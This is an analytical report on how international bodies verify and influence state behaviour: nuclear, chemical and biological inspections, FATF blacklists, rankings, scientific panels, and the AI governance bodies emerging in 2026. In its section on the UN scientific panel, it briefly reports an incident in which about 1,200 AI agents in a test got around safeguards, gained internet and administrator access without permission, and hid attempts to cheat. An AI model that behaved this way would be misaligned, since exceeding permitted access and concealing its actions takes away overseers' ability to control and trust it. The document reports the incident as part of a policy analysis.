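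Special inspections remain available where the protocol does not apply, but the IAEA has been reluctant to ask for them. In 2010 Olli Heinonen, its former chief inspector, urged it to demand one in Syria, where Israel had bombed a suspected reactor in 2007. Arms Control Law's *An IAEA Special Inspection of Parchin?* (2013) argues that officials and specialists who call for such inspections misunderstand their legal character. The agency never demanded one in Syria. A second public refusal might have further weakened its right to special inspections, though leaving that right unused for decades hasn't strengthened it either.

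### Iran before and after the 2025 strikes

In 2002, an exiled opposition group revealed a secret Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions when Iran ignored its demands, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In a 2015 deal with six powers, Iran accepted limits on enrichment and unusually close inspection in return for sanctions relief. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was within the main limits, but the United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then began to exceed those limits.

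Inspectors still had a good view of the declared plants. In late 2024 the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz were under regular inspection, according to a statement from the IAEA (2024). By June 2025 the agency could put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kg:

uranium-235 in the stock = 440.9 × 0.60 = 265 kg

265 ÷ 25 = 10.6 significant quantities

This matches a warning by Rafael Grossi, the agency's current head, that Iran could make as many as ten bombs if it chose to (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026).

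On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States later joined the bombing. Israel had prepared the campaign well in advance, so the board's finding did not cause it.

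Iran's parliament suspended cooperation later that month, complaining that the agency had not condemned the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The IAEA (2025) reported that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones. A second war began on 28 February 2026. In June a provisional US-Iran deal called for inspectors to have access, but Iran said the key sites would stay closed until a final agreement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*.

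*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in Iran in the latest quarter were at the Bushehr power plant. The IAEA does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. In November it told members that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency was reporting its own lack of knowledge, since its inspectors cannot reach the uranium and have no evidence that Iran has moved it into a weapons programme.

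Iran's ambassador told the board that the sites were closed because the attacks had made safe access impossible. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical obstacle remained. Even if the four governments are right, a government that expects more bombing has a reason to hide its uranium whether or not it wants a weapon. The United States was also demanding access to sites it had bombed, which made it harder for inspectors to appear neutral.

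Penalties have not reopened the sites. UN sanctions returned in September 2025 under an unusual rule in the 2015 deal, which restored them unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, so Russia and China could not veto their return. The board voted 23 to 3 in September 2026 to report Iran to the Council again. Russia and China voted against, and they can veto any new measures. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi was still asking Iran for access in October, at a Security Council meeting.

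The table shows how the Council responded each time the IAEA's board reported a state for breaking its obligations, except for Romania and Libya, whose governments had admitted their breaches and were cooperating.

| State and year of report | Security Council's response |
|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Demanded full disclosure, with sanctions already in force |
| North Korea, 1993 | Asked it to stay in the treaty |
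| North Korea, 2003 | Took no measures until 2006, when North Korea tested missiles and a bomb |
| Iran, 2006 | Made demands, then imposed sanctions |
| Syria, 2011 | Took no action |
| Iran, 2026 | Action unlikely, with Russia and China opposed |

### When governments share intelligence

Inspectors can't search a whole country, so they need to know where to look. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs 2012) describes how the IAEA has relied more on outside information since 1991, including some from governments' intelligence services. Those governments often have good reasons to withhold what they know. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, and Serbian leaders used the warning to destroy the evidence.

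Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call this problem a disclosure dilemma. A government gains if its intelligence exposes a violation, but loses if the violator learns how it collects intelligence and adapts. An organization can help by receiving the material in private, checking it and publishing only its conclusions. Suppose that exposing a hidden plant is worth 5 to a government, and revealing its methods would cost it 20:

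public disclosure: 5 − 20 = −15

private disclosure with a 10% chance of a leak: 5 − (0.10 × 20) = 3

The government will share only in the second case. Almost half of international organizations have some process for handling sensitive information, by Carnegie and Carson's count.

Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, analyzed new data on intelligence given to the IAEA and studied every known case of nuclear proliferation. They found that stronger protection of secrets led governments to share more intelligence, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The fall is surprising because extra intelligence alone should have produced more suspicions. But the agency also gained wider access and better technology in the same period that it improved its secrecy, and these causes are hard to separate using one agency's history.

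Secrecy also gives influence to the governments that know most. *Secrets in Global Governance* warns that these governments can share or withhold information to decide who gets scrutiny. *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of the book, gives the example that Iran receives more attention than Pakistan because the United States shares the most information with the IAEA. The comparison is a little unfair, because Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and only some of its facilities are open to inspectors.

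Governments that know about a violation sometimes hide it. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson used declassified American documents and found that US leaders obscured other countries' nuclear violations when they thought the violation was irreversible and publicity would encourage more states to break the rules. A clean report from inspectors who depend on such a government is therefore weaker evidence of compliance than it seems.

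Intelligence can also be wrong or forged. Two former IAEA officials, Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, complained that the agency had no transparent process for authenticating material, according to LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*. Russia and Iran have attacked the approach as "intelligence-driven". But if inspectors refused such material, they would miss much that states hide. In 2018 Israeli agents took half a ton of files from Tehran that identified nuclear facilities the IAEA had not known about, according to FDD (2019), a Washington think tank that campaigned against the 2015 deal. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both spies and inspectors but considers it critical to verification.

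### Iraq in 2003

Inspectors' independence from the governments that supplied them mattered most in Iraq. The UN Special Commission had supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, but it borrowed many of its staff from governments, and the United States used it as cover for spying on Iraq. Its inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. The Security Council replaced it with a new commission, led by Blix, whose inspectors were UN employees. A 0.8% share of Iraq's supervised oil sales funded the new commission, so no member state could cut off its money alone.

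Inspectors returned in November 2002. The new commission carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in under four months. It found no stocks of banned weapons, but it found missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and Iraq destroyed about 70 of them under supervision. The IAEA told the Security Council in March 2003 that it had no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. It also judged that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. The United States and Britain invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stocks in 1991.

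Clawson thinks that Blix later claimed too much for these inspections. The inspectors had been away for years and back for only a few months, so in his view Blix could have said that there was no evidence of chemical weapons, but not that Iraq had none. How much an empty search should reassure people depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose an analyst began 80% sure that Iraq had weapons, and thought that a search would find them 60% of the time if they existed. After an unsuccessful search:

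chance that Iraq has weapons = (0.8 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2) = 62%

If a longer search would find them 90% of the time, the same calculation gives 29%. Blix had asked for months more, which would have strengthened his evidence, but the US and British governments were unwilling to wait.

The episode also complicates the model in which states comply to avoid a penalty for cheating. The threat of force probably got the inspectors back into Iraq. But a threat gives a government a reason to cooperate only if cooperating will prevent the attack, and Iraq was invaded even though it had given up its weapons. Iraq had also obstructed inspectors for years, so other governments could draw more than one lesson from the invasion.

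### Chemical weapons

The OPCW has stronger formal powers than the IAEA. It oversees a convention that came into force in 1997 and bans chemical weapons for every member, including the great powers. Its inspectors watched members destroy all 72,304 tonnes of their declared stocks. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. Inspectors also visit about 240 chemical plants in a normal year.

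The selection problem applies even to this success. Before the convention existed, the United States and the Soviet Union, which held most of the stocks, had already agreed to get rid of most of their ageing weapons. Inspectors gave each side reason to believe that the other was doing it. Russia and the United States both missed the final 2012 deadline, and neither suffered a penalty.

A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, although it can cover equipment and documents unrelated to chemical weapons. The executive council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which requires three quarters of its 41 members:

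0.75 × 41 = 30.75, so 31 votes

A challenge inspection goes ahead if the OPCW's council is divided. Yet in nearly thirty years no state has requested one. A government that did would have to reveal what it suspected, could be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and might face a demand for an inspection in return. After the nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury in 2018, Britain blamed Russia but asked the OPCW only to identify the poison. The power to demand an inspection may still deter some cheating, but nobody can tell how much because no state has used it.

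The OPCW's first Director-General, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, lost his job in 2002, two years after members had unanimously reappointed him. The United States accused him of mismanagement and threatened to withhold its dues. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have sent inspectors there and weakened the case for war. Members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstaining. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not get his post back. This is the kind of interference that Lall describes.

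Syria was the OPCW's hardest case. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of air strikes. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries shipped out and destroyed. But inspectors kept finding gaps in its declaration, and chemical attacks continued. A joint UN and OPCW team blamed the government for several of them, but the team's mandate ended in 2017 after Russia vetoed its renewal.

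Britain and its allies then took the matter to the OPCW, where nobody has a veto. In June 2018 members voted 82 to 24 to let the organization name those responsible for attacks:

82 ÷ (82 + 24) = 77%, above the required two thirds

The OPCW's new team blamed the Syrian air force for chemical attacks in 2020, and members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Majority voting let the organization act where the Security Council could not. Bashar al-Assad's government still held power until rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

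The inspectors had been right to doubt Assad's declaration, but they could prove it only after a new government let them look for what he had hidden. In August 2026 they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that he had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Members had restored Syria's rights by consensus in July, the Syrian state news agency reports (Eyon, 2026, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*). The same agency reports that inspectors verified the destruction of a first chemical missile in November (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*).

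### Biological weapons and nuclear tests

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but provides for no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped sponsor it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected the truth but had no way to check. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

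The convention had no permanent staff until 2006, when members created a support unit of three people. They later agreed to add a fourth. The unit organizes meetings and collects annual reports, which many members do not submit. A member can take a complaint to the Security Council, but only Russia has done so. In 2022 it accused the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine and asked the Council to investigate. Two Council members voted for the proposal, three voted against, and ten abstained.

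Germ weapons are hard to inspect because a vaccine factory uses much the same equipment as a weapons plant, and a small sample can grow into a large stock within days. This has persuaded some governments that inspection would give false confidence. But Iraq's biological programme did leave traces. The Special Commission learned from foreign suppliers that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, while its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year:

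39,000 ÷ 200 = 195 years' supply

Iraq could not explain the difference, and in July 1995 it admitted that it had produced biological agents for an offensive programme but still denied having put them into weapons. It admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with them only in August, after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. The inspectors had years of access and trade records from other countries, and they were looking for a large state programme, so the case doesn't show that routine visits to every laboratory would work.

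The nuclear test-ban monitors have working equipment but no treaty in force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. A preparatory commission in Vienna has built about 300 stations that monitor the ground, sea and air for shock waves and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. They detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, including the first, which released less energy than a thousand tonnes of TNT.

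North Korea could not refuse this kind of monitoring, because the shock waves crossed its borders. But the network has weak points. In 2019 several Russian stations stopped sending data after a deadly explosion at a missile test site. Very small nuclear tests may also escape detection, and monitors cannot visit a suspicious site until the treaty is in force. Even then, 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to approve each visit. Under the chemical weapons convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it.

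### Powerful protectors and missing cases

The Security Council forced Iraq to accept inspectors, but North Korea, Syria and Iran have all kept them out. Syria was weak, but Russia protected it, as China protected North Korea. The Council's five permanent members are even better protected from forced inspections. Each has a veto, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets them keep nuclear weapons, so the IAEA inspects only the civilian facilities they choose to offer.

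The IAEA has treated Western allies gently too. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77%. The IAEA's board expressed concern but did not report the country to the Security Council. South Korea's alliance with the United States may explain this, but so may its cooperation and the fact that the quantity was far too small for a bomb.

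These cases can't show the average effect of inspection, because researchers and journalists write about cases that went wrong. The IAEA carries out around 3,000 inspections and other visits a year, and most of them attract no attention. Some may have stopped a government from diverting material, but an official who decides not to cheat rarely leaves a record of that decision. The statistical estimate for the Non-Proliferation Treaty covers many more countries, but it cannot separate the effect of inspections from the treaty's other effects.

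Inspections of cooperative governments also get little attention. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It then opened its sites and records to the IAEA, whose inspectors compared decades of production figures with the uranium that remained and found no sign that any was missing. The inspectors needed no threats or defectors, because the government wanted other countries to believe it had disarmed.

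## Influence without inspectors: blacklists, rankings, scientific reports and experiments

Some organizations change what governments do without the right to enter sites or impose sanctions. They publish judgements that banks, investors or voters act on. The best-studied example is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing.

### The Financial Action Task Force and its lists

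The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to deal with drug money. It has no treaty, and its recommendations are not legally binding. *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022), a review of the political scientist Julia Morse's book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, reports that the FATF had 39 members and a staff of 65 in Paris in 2022. Through nine regional bodies, more than 200 jurisdictions have agreed to follow its standards, although most had no vote on them.

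Officials from other governments grade each country's laws and how well it applies them. A country with too many failing grades gets time to improve, and if it makes too little progress, the FATF names it publicly. Most of the named countries have promised reforms and go on a "grey list". A few go on a "black list", and the FATF asks governments to take precautions or countermeasures against them.

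Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that banks then become the enforcers. National regulators require banks to check risky customers more closely and fine them if they don't. Standard Chartered, for example, had to pay $1.1 billion for money laundering and sanctions breaches. A bank may struggle to judge how risky a foreign customer is, but it can easily check whether the customer's country is on a list. It may then delay payments, charge more or end the relationship. Bankers in the listed country lose business and press their government to pass the laws the FATF wants. In the Philippines, the firms that handle money sent home by workers abroad were important advocates of reform.

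When the FATF published its June grey list, it said it was not calling for extra checks on the countries named, and it discouraged banks from cutting off whole classes of customers (FATF 2026).

Morse gave her main comparison in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center. In 2009, about 20% of the countries that the FATF never listed had a strong law against financing terrorism, and none of the countries it went on to list had one. Countries that stayed off the list had only about a 25% chance of having such a law after 60 months, whereas almost all listed countries had adopted one. Morse also put listed countries at eight times as likely to adopt a strong law. If this means eight times the rate at any given moment, the two results fit together:

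listed countries with a strong law after 60 months = 1 − 0.75^8 = 90%

Selection bias is less of a worry here than with most treaties, because the FATF lists the countries with the weakest laws rather than those already inclined to comply. But those countries also had the most room to improve, and many needed to pass the law to get off the list. Germany and Brazil, which the FATF did not list, took longer to pass it than some listed countries. The comparison is good evidence that listing speeds up legislation, but it doesn't show that banks are the reason.

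### Whether banks punish listed countries

In *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (2021), Case-Ruchala and Nance questioned the role of banks. In the final version of their research, they reran Morse's estimate of how listing affects foreign banks' lending. Gaps in the economic data had cut her sample from 47 listed countries to ten, so they tried two ways of using more of the records.

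| Records used | Number of quarterly records | Estimated change in lending | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with complete economic data | 656 | −14% | Yes |
| All available, without adjusting for economic conditions | 2,680 | −3% | No |
| Most countries, with missing figures filled in statistically | 2,500 | +5% | No |

Case-Ruchala and Nance also found that listing had no consistent effect on foreign investment or World Bank aid. Their interviews suggested that a list of countries adds little because banks consult dozens or even hundreds of lists and buy detailed information about individual customers. The researchers concluded that governments reform because they believe listing will hurt their economies, even though it generally doesn't.

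Their evidence does not rule out a real penalty. A newer statistical method gave a range from a 35% fall in lending to a 26% rise, which includes Morse's 14% fall. Slower payments and higher fees could also hurt businesses without changing total lending much. The disagreement matters for anyone who wants to copy the FATF, because a threat that works only through fear could weaken once governments learn that being listed does little harm.

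### Laws on paper and the cost to poor countries

Neither side has shown that the lists reduce crime. Zerden notes that Morse's book does not test whether less illicit money moves around the world, and Morse acknowledges this. Morse told the UCLA audience that terrorist attacks fall after countries adopt strong laws, but this is only a correlation, she said. Nearly 70% of the jurisdictions that the FATF has assessed have major or structural weaknesses in prosecuting terrorist financing, according to Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance*.

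A field experiment found a similar gap between rules and practice. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to incorporation firms in 182 countries, asking them to set up companies whose real owners would be hard to trace. Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and mentioning the FATF's standards made no clear difference. Firms in rich countries were less careful than those in tax havens.

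The FATF has started to respond to this problem by adopting the first reports from a new round of evaluations that gives more weight to results (FATF, 2025). At the same meeting, it took Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa off the grey list. It added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea in February 2026 and Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq in June, when the list had 22 names. In October it removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Ghosh and Strohecker (2026), in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, report that Vietnam stayed on the grey list with a warning about slow reform. The black list still consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

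Most countries on the grey list are poor or middle-income, and critics see the system as a way for large economies to impose their priorities on small ones. Morse points out that US rules on trusts and property attract illicit money. But she also counted at least 18 official American allies among the countries named, so the United States does not simply control the list.

The side effects are harder to defend. International banks have withdrawn from parts of the Caribbean, and for a time none would serve Vanuatu or Nauru. As a result, people with no connection to crime pay more to receive money from relatives. Other banking rules contributed to the withdrawals, but the FATF cannot tell banks how severely to react. In June 2026, the FATF changed its standard on terrorism sanctions to protect humanitarian aid, which helps relief agencies but not small banks that have lost their foreign partners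 (FATF, 2026).

### Rankings and pressure on the people who compile them

Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons argue that ratings and rankings influence governments because they make countries easy to compare and repeat the comparison every year. A minister can ignore a long report on business law, but if the country falls below its neighbour in a ranking, journalists will ask why. Kelley and Simmons brought together research on this in *The Power of Global Performance Indicators* (2020).

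The American government's annual report on human trafficking sorts countries into tiers according to what their governments do about the problem, and puts doubtful cases on a watch list. In *Politics by Number* (2015), Kelley and Simmons found that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once they appeared in the report, and also when they were on the watch list. But countries in the lowest tier can lose some American aid, so embarrassment isn't the only pressure. An international body without money to withhold should expect its rankings to have less influence.

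Kelley and Simmons, with Rush Doshi, also studied the World Bank's *Doing Business* report, which ranked up to 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. The Bank could not order governments to change those rules, but *The Power of Ranking* (2019) found that governments responded to being ranked, and some set up special units to improve their position. One possible reason is that rankings influence investors. In the study's experiment, information about a country's rank affected how American portfolio managers viewed it as a place to invest, although they did not have to invest real money.

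India made improving its *Doing Business* rank a national goal and rose from 142nd in the report published in 2014 to 63rd in the one published in 2019. The World Bank measured India's rules only in Delhi and Mumbai, so reforms in two cities could raise the country's rank. Written rules can also differ greatly from practice. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015), in *How Business Is Done in the Developing World*, found almost no correlation between the delays that *Doing Business* recorded and those that firms reported in the Bank's own surveys.

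The ranking's influence eventually led to its end. In 2017 a draft put China 85th, seven places below its previous rank. The Bank was then asking its members, including China, for more capital. According to an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, staff changed some of China's data under pressure from senior managers, and the published report put it back at 78th. Countries in the middle of the table had very similar scores, so small changes to the data were enough to raise China's rank. The investigators also found that staff altered data for the report published in 2019 so that Saudi Arabia would replace Jordan as the most improved country.

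WilmerHale reported its findings in September 2021, and the Bank ended *Doing Business* the next day. The investigators traced part of the pressure over China to Kristalina Georgieva, who was the Bank's chief executive in 2017 and led the IMF when the report came out. She denied wrongdoing, and the IMF's board kept her in her post after finding that the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly.

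The Bank was especially vulnerable because the governments it ranked were also its shareholders and clients, and some paid it for advice on reforms that could raise their rank. The American trafficking report has had a similar problem. Reuters reported in 2015 that senior officials had overruled the State Department's own analysts in 14 of 17 disputed ratings, including one for Malaysia, which was then negotiating a trade deal with Washington. In both cases, managers who wanted something from a government could influence its rating. The Bank's replacement, *Business Ready*, which first appeared in 2024, publishes its underlying data so outsiders can check the calculations. It also scores several aspects of the business environment separately, so journalists have no single number to put in a headline, which may reduce both the pressure on staff and the report's influence.

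### Scientific reports

Scientific panels tell governments what researchers know about a problem, usually without grading them. In *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), Mitchell, Clark, Cash and Dickson compared cases in which such reports affected policy with cases in which they did not. They concluded that a report has influence when its users consider it relevant to decisions they face, scientifically credible, and fair in whose concerns and knowledge it includes. Different users can judge the same report differently. An estimate of average global warming may satisfy a climate negotiator but be useless to a town deciding how high to build a sea wall.

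The way researchers produce a report affects all three judgements. When European governments negotiated cuts in sulphur pollution in the early 1990s, they used a computer model from a research institute in Austria. National officials had supplied data for the model and could check how it represented their country, so they had less reason to dismiss its results. In 1995, scientists published the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which ran to more than 1,100 pages. The members of the biodiversity treaty had not commissioned it, and governments made little use of it.

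This explanation is plausible but hard to test. Researchers often ask users whether they found a report relevant or fair only after the users know whether it had any effect. A government that dislikes a conclusion for economic reasons may also complain that the process was unfair.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), often cited as a model for the UN's scientific panel on AI, gives governments an unusually large role. Its authors review published research rather than doing their own. For the first part of its latest assessment, published in 2021, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 papers, addressed about 78,000 comments from experts and governments, and then drafted a short summary for policymakers.

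Delegates from the IPCC's 195 member governments go through this summary line by line, and any government can object to a sentence. The authors explain the evidence and can reject wording that the full report does not support. If the disagreement continues, a smaller group looks for a compromise. The sentence normally goes in only once nobody objects. Governments also accept the full report, but they do not rewrite its chapters.

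This gives every government a chance to challenge the science before publication, which makes the summary hard to disown later. It also lets one government block an inconvenient sentence. At the 2014 meeting in Berlin, delegates removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. Robert Stavins, one of the lead authors, complained that they had also deleted almost three quarters of the text on international cooperation. The material survived in the full report, which far fewer people read. The Berlin deletions were not typical, though. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach et al., 2016) found that government revisions generally made the summaries longer, often by adding explanation.

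Approving a scientific report does not oblige a government to act on it or even to praise it. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of a report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. Two months later, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the report. Britain's government, by contrast, asked its climate advisers to reconsider the national target in light of the report, and in June 2019 it made net zero emissions by 2050 a legal requirement. Britain already had a climate law and an expert committee that could use the findings to advise the government.

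Line-by-line approval also does not catch every scientific mistake. The IPCC's 2007 assessment wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim was in a chapter rather than the summary, but it still damaged the panel's credibility when journalists publicized it in 2010.

### Experiments on citizens and officials

Researchers can test some of these effects by randomly varying what people learn about an international body's view. In *Factors Associated With US Adults' Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination*, Kreps and colleagues (2020) asked 1,971 Americans to choose between hypothetical vaccines. People were six percentage points more likely to choose a vaccine endorsed by WHO than one endorsed by President Trump, and nine points more likely if the American public health agency endorsed it. Raising a vaccine's effectiveness from 50% to 90% added 16 points. Because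 the comparison was with a president who divided the public, the study doesn't show how WHO's endorsement would compare with no endorsement.

Foreign criticism can also influence voters. *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements* (Tingley and Tomz 2022) found that, in national samples of Americans, criticism from other countries increased support for keeping the commitments in the Paris climate agreement. The effect was stronger among Democrats than among Republicans, and a government that was partly complying could weaken the effect by defending its record. By contrast, *A Nationalist Backlash to International Refugee Law* (Cope and Crabtree 2020) found that people in Turkey became less willing to accept refugees after learning that international law required it.

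Officials are harder to recruit, but Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) did so for *How Research Affects Policy*, a study of 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. They invited some mayors to a short session on research showing that reminder letters help to collect taxes. The invitation made a municipality 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters, an increase of about a third. The study changed real policy, although the advice came from researchers, not an international organization.

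Election observers provide a test in which an international body was involved. They can watch and report, but cannot punish anyone. For Armenia's 2003 presidential election, the observers' routes had no apparent connection to how each area was likely to vote. Hyde (2007), in *The Observer Effect in International Politics*, compared the incumbent's share of the first-round vote:

polling stations without observers − stations with observers = 54.2% − 48.3% = 5.9 percentage points

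Hyde attributes the gap to less fraud where observers were present. If officials moved some of the fraud to other stations, the gap overstates the total reduction.

These results are a weak guide to how national governments would behave. Survey respondents read one message, usually without hearing from opponents, and face no consequences for their answer. Public support may also have little effect on a government that does not expect to lose votes over the issue. The Brazilian mayors could send tax reminders cheaply and on their own authority. A national leader deciding whether to restrict a profitable industry has to deal with companies that would lose money, ministries that disagree and rival countries that might not follow.

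## International AI bodies as they stand in late 2026

No international body can enter an AI company, inspect its computers or penalize a government for letting the company take risks. Existing bodies publish reports, hold conferences, compare testing methods or offer training. Like scientific panels in other fields, they depend on governments and companies choosing to act.

Of the five main international AI bodies, only the World AI Cooperation Organization would be a new international organization with its own member states and permanent staff, and it is not yet operating. The United Nations runs two others, a scientific panel and a yearly forum. The remaining two are a network of national testing institutes and a treaty that the Council of Europe administers.

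### The United Nations panel and dialogue

UN members agreed in September 2024 to set up a scientific panel on AI and a forum where governments could discuss how to govern it. The General Assembly created both in August 2025.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts, who serve as individuals, not as delegates of their countries. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Guterres announced in February 2026 that they were in place (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*).

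According to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), the Panel writes annual reports on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, along with briefs on new problems. It reviews existing research but does not tell governments which policies to adopt, and it cannot demand documents or test results from companies. It has no separate budget for staff because the resolution that created it directed the Secretary-General to support it within existing resources, so its work competes with the UN's other tasks for those resources.

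The Panel has still worked quickly. It released a preliminary report in July 2026, according to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026). The Panel's first brief followed on 21 September and covered a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke in between May and July during a test that OpenAI had started.

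About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the period the Panel examined. They got around the test's safeguards, gained internet and administrator access without permission, and hid attempts to cheat. The Panel found that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It also warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

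This brief came out about two months after the break-in ended, whereas an IPCC assessment takes years. The Panel is faster partly because governments do not have to approve its text, but that also makes it easier for them to disown its findings. Although the Panel could study this incident because it had become known, it could not have made a company disclose a secret one.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum open to every member state. It meets once a year for up to two days. Its two chairs summarize the discussion, and governments do not vote. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the first session, in Geneva in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. Guterres said that for 111 of those countries it was their first discussion of AI anywhere (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai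 Safety Framework*, 2026).

The session did not bring the two leading AI powers closer together. The United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a way to narrow inequality, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The most concrete results were four measures that Guterres announced, none of which obliges governments to act: a pledge on child safety, a fund for AI, a network for sharing skills and an initiative on AI's environmental effects.

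The Dialogue meets next in New York in May 2027. Tony Oweke, who helped establish both UN bodies as an adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that the only built-in chance to strengthen them is a review in 2027 or 2028. A member state could propose a new resolution sooner, but Oweke thinks a larger role for the UN would require winning over the American government, which he called "an extremely uphill task".

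### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 and hosted the signing of its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Twenty-nine countries signed that day. Eight more joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from a European project that follows standard-setting in China. Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reports that there were 38 founding members by November.

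The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. The United States, the EU's member states and India have stayed out. India is the only founding member of the BRICS group of emerging economies not to join, according to *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* in India's World. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 members have nearly half of the world's population and territory, but their share of the population is nearer to 40% based on UN figures. WAICO includes China, one of the two leading AI powers, and many countries with little AI industry of their own.

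*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that should help AI develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". It operates outside the UN system, according to *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (Caixin Global, 2026), although Guterres attended the signing. A Council will make decisions, and a Secretariat in Shanghai will carry them out. The Council can also admit observers and set up working groups.

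SESEC's summary of the agreement does not give the Council's voting rule or a formula for sharing costs, and WAICO was still choosing its leaders when SESEC wrote it. The voting rule, the cost formula and the choice of leaders will affect how much freedom the staff have. If China, as founder and host, pays most of the costs, the Secretariat will depend on one government more than WHO did on the United States, even if every member has an equal vote.

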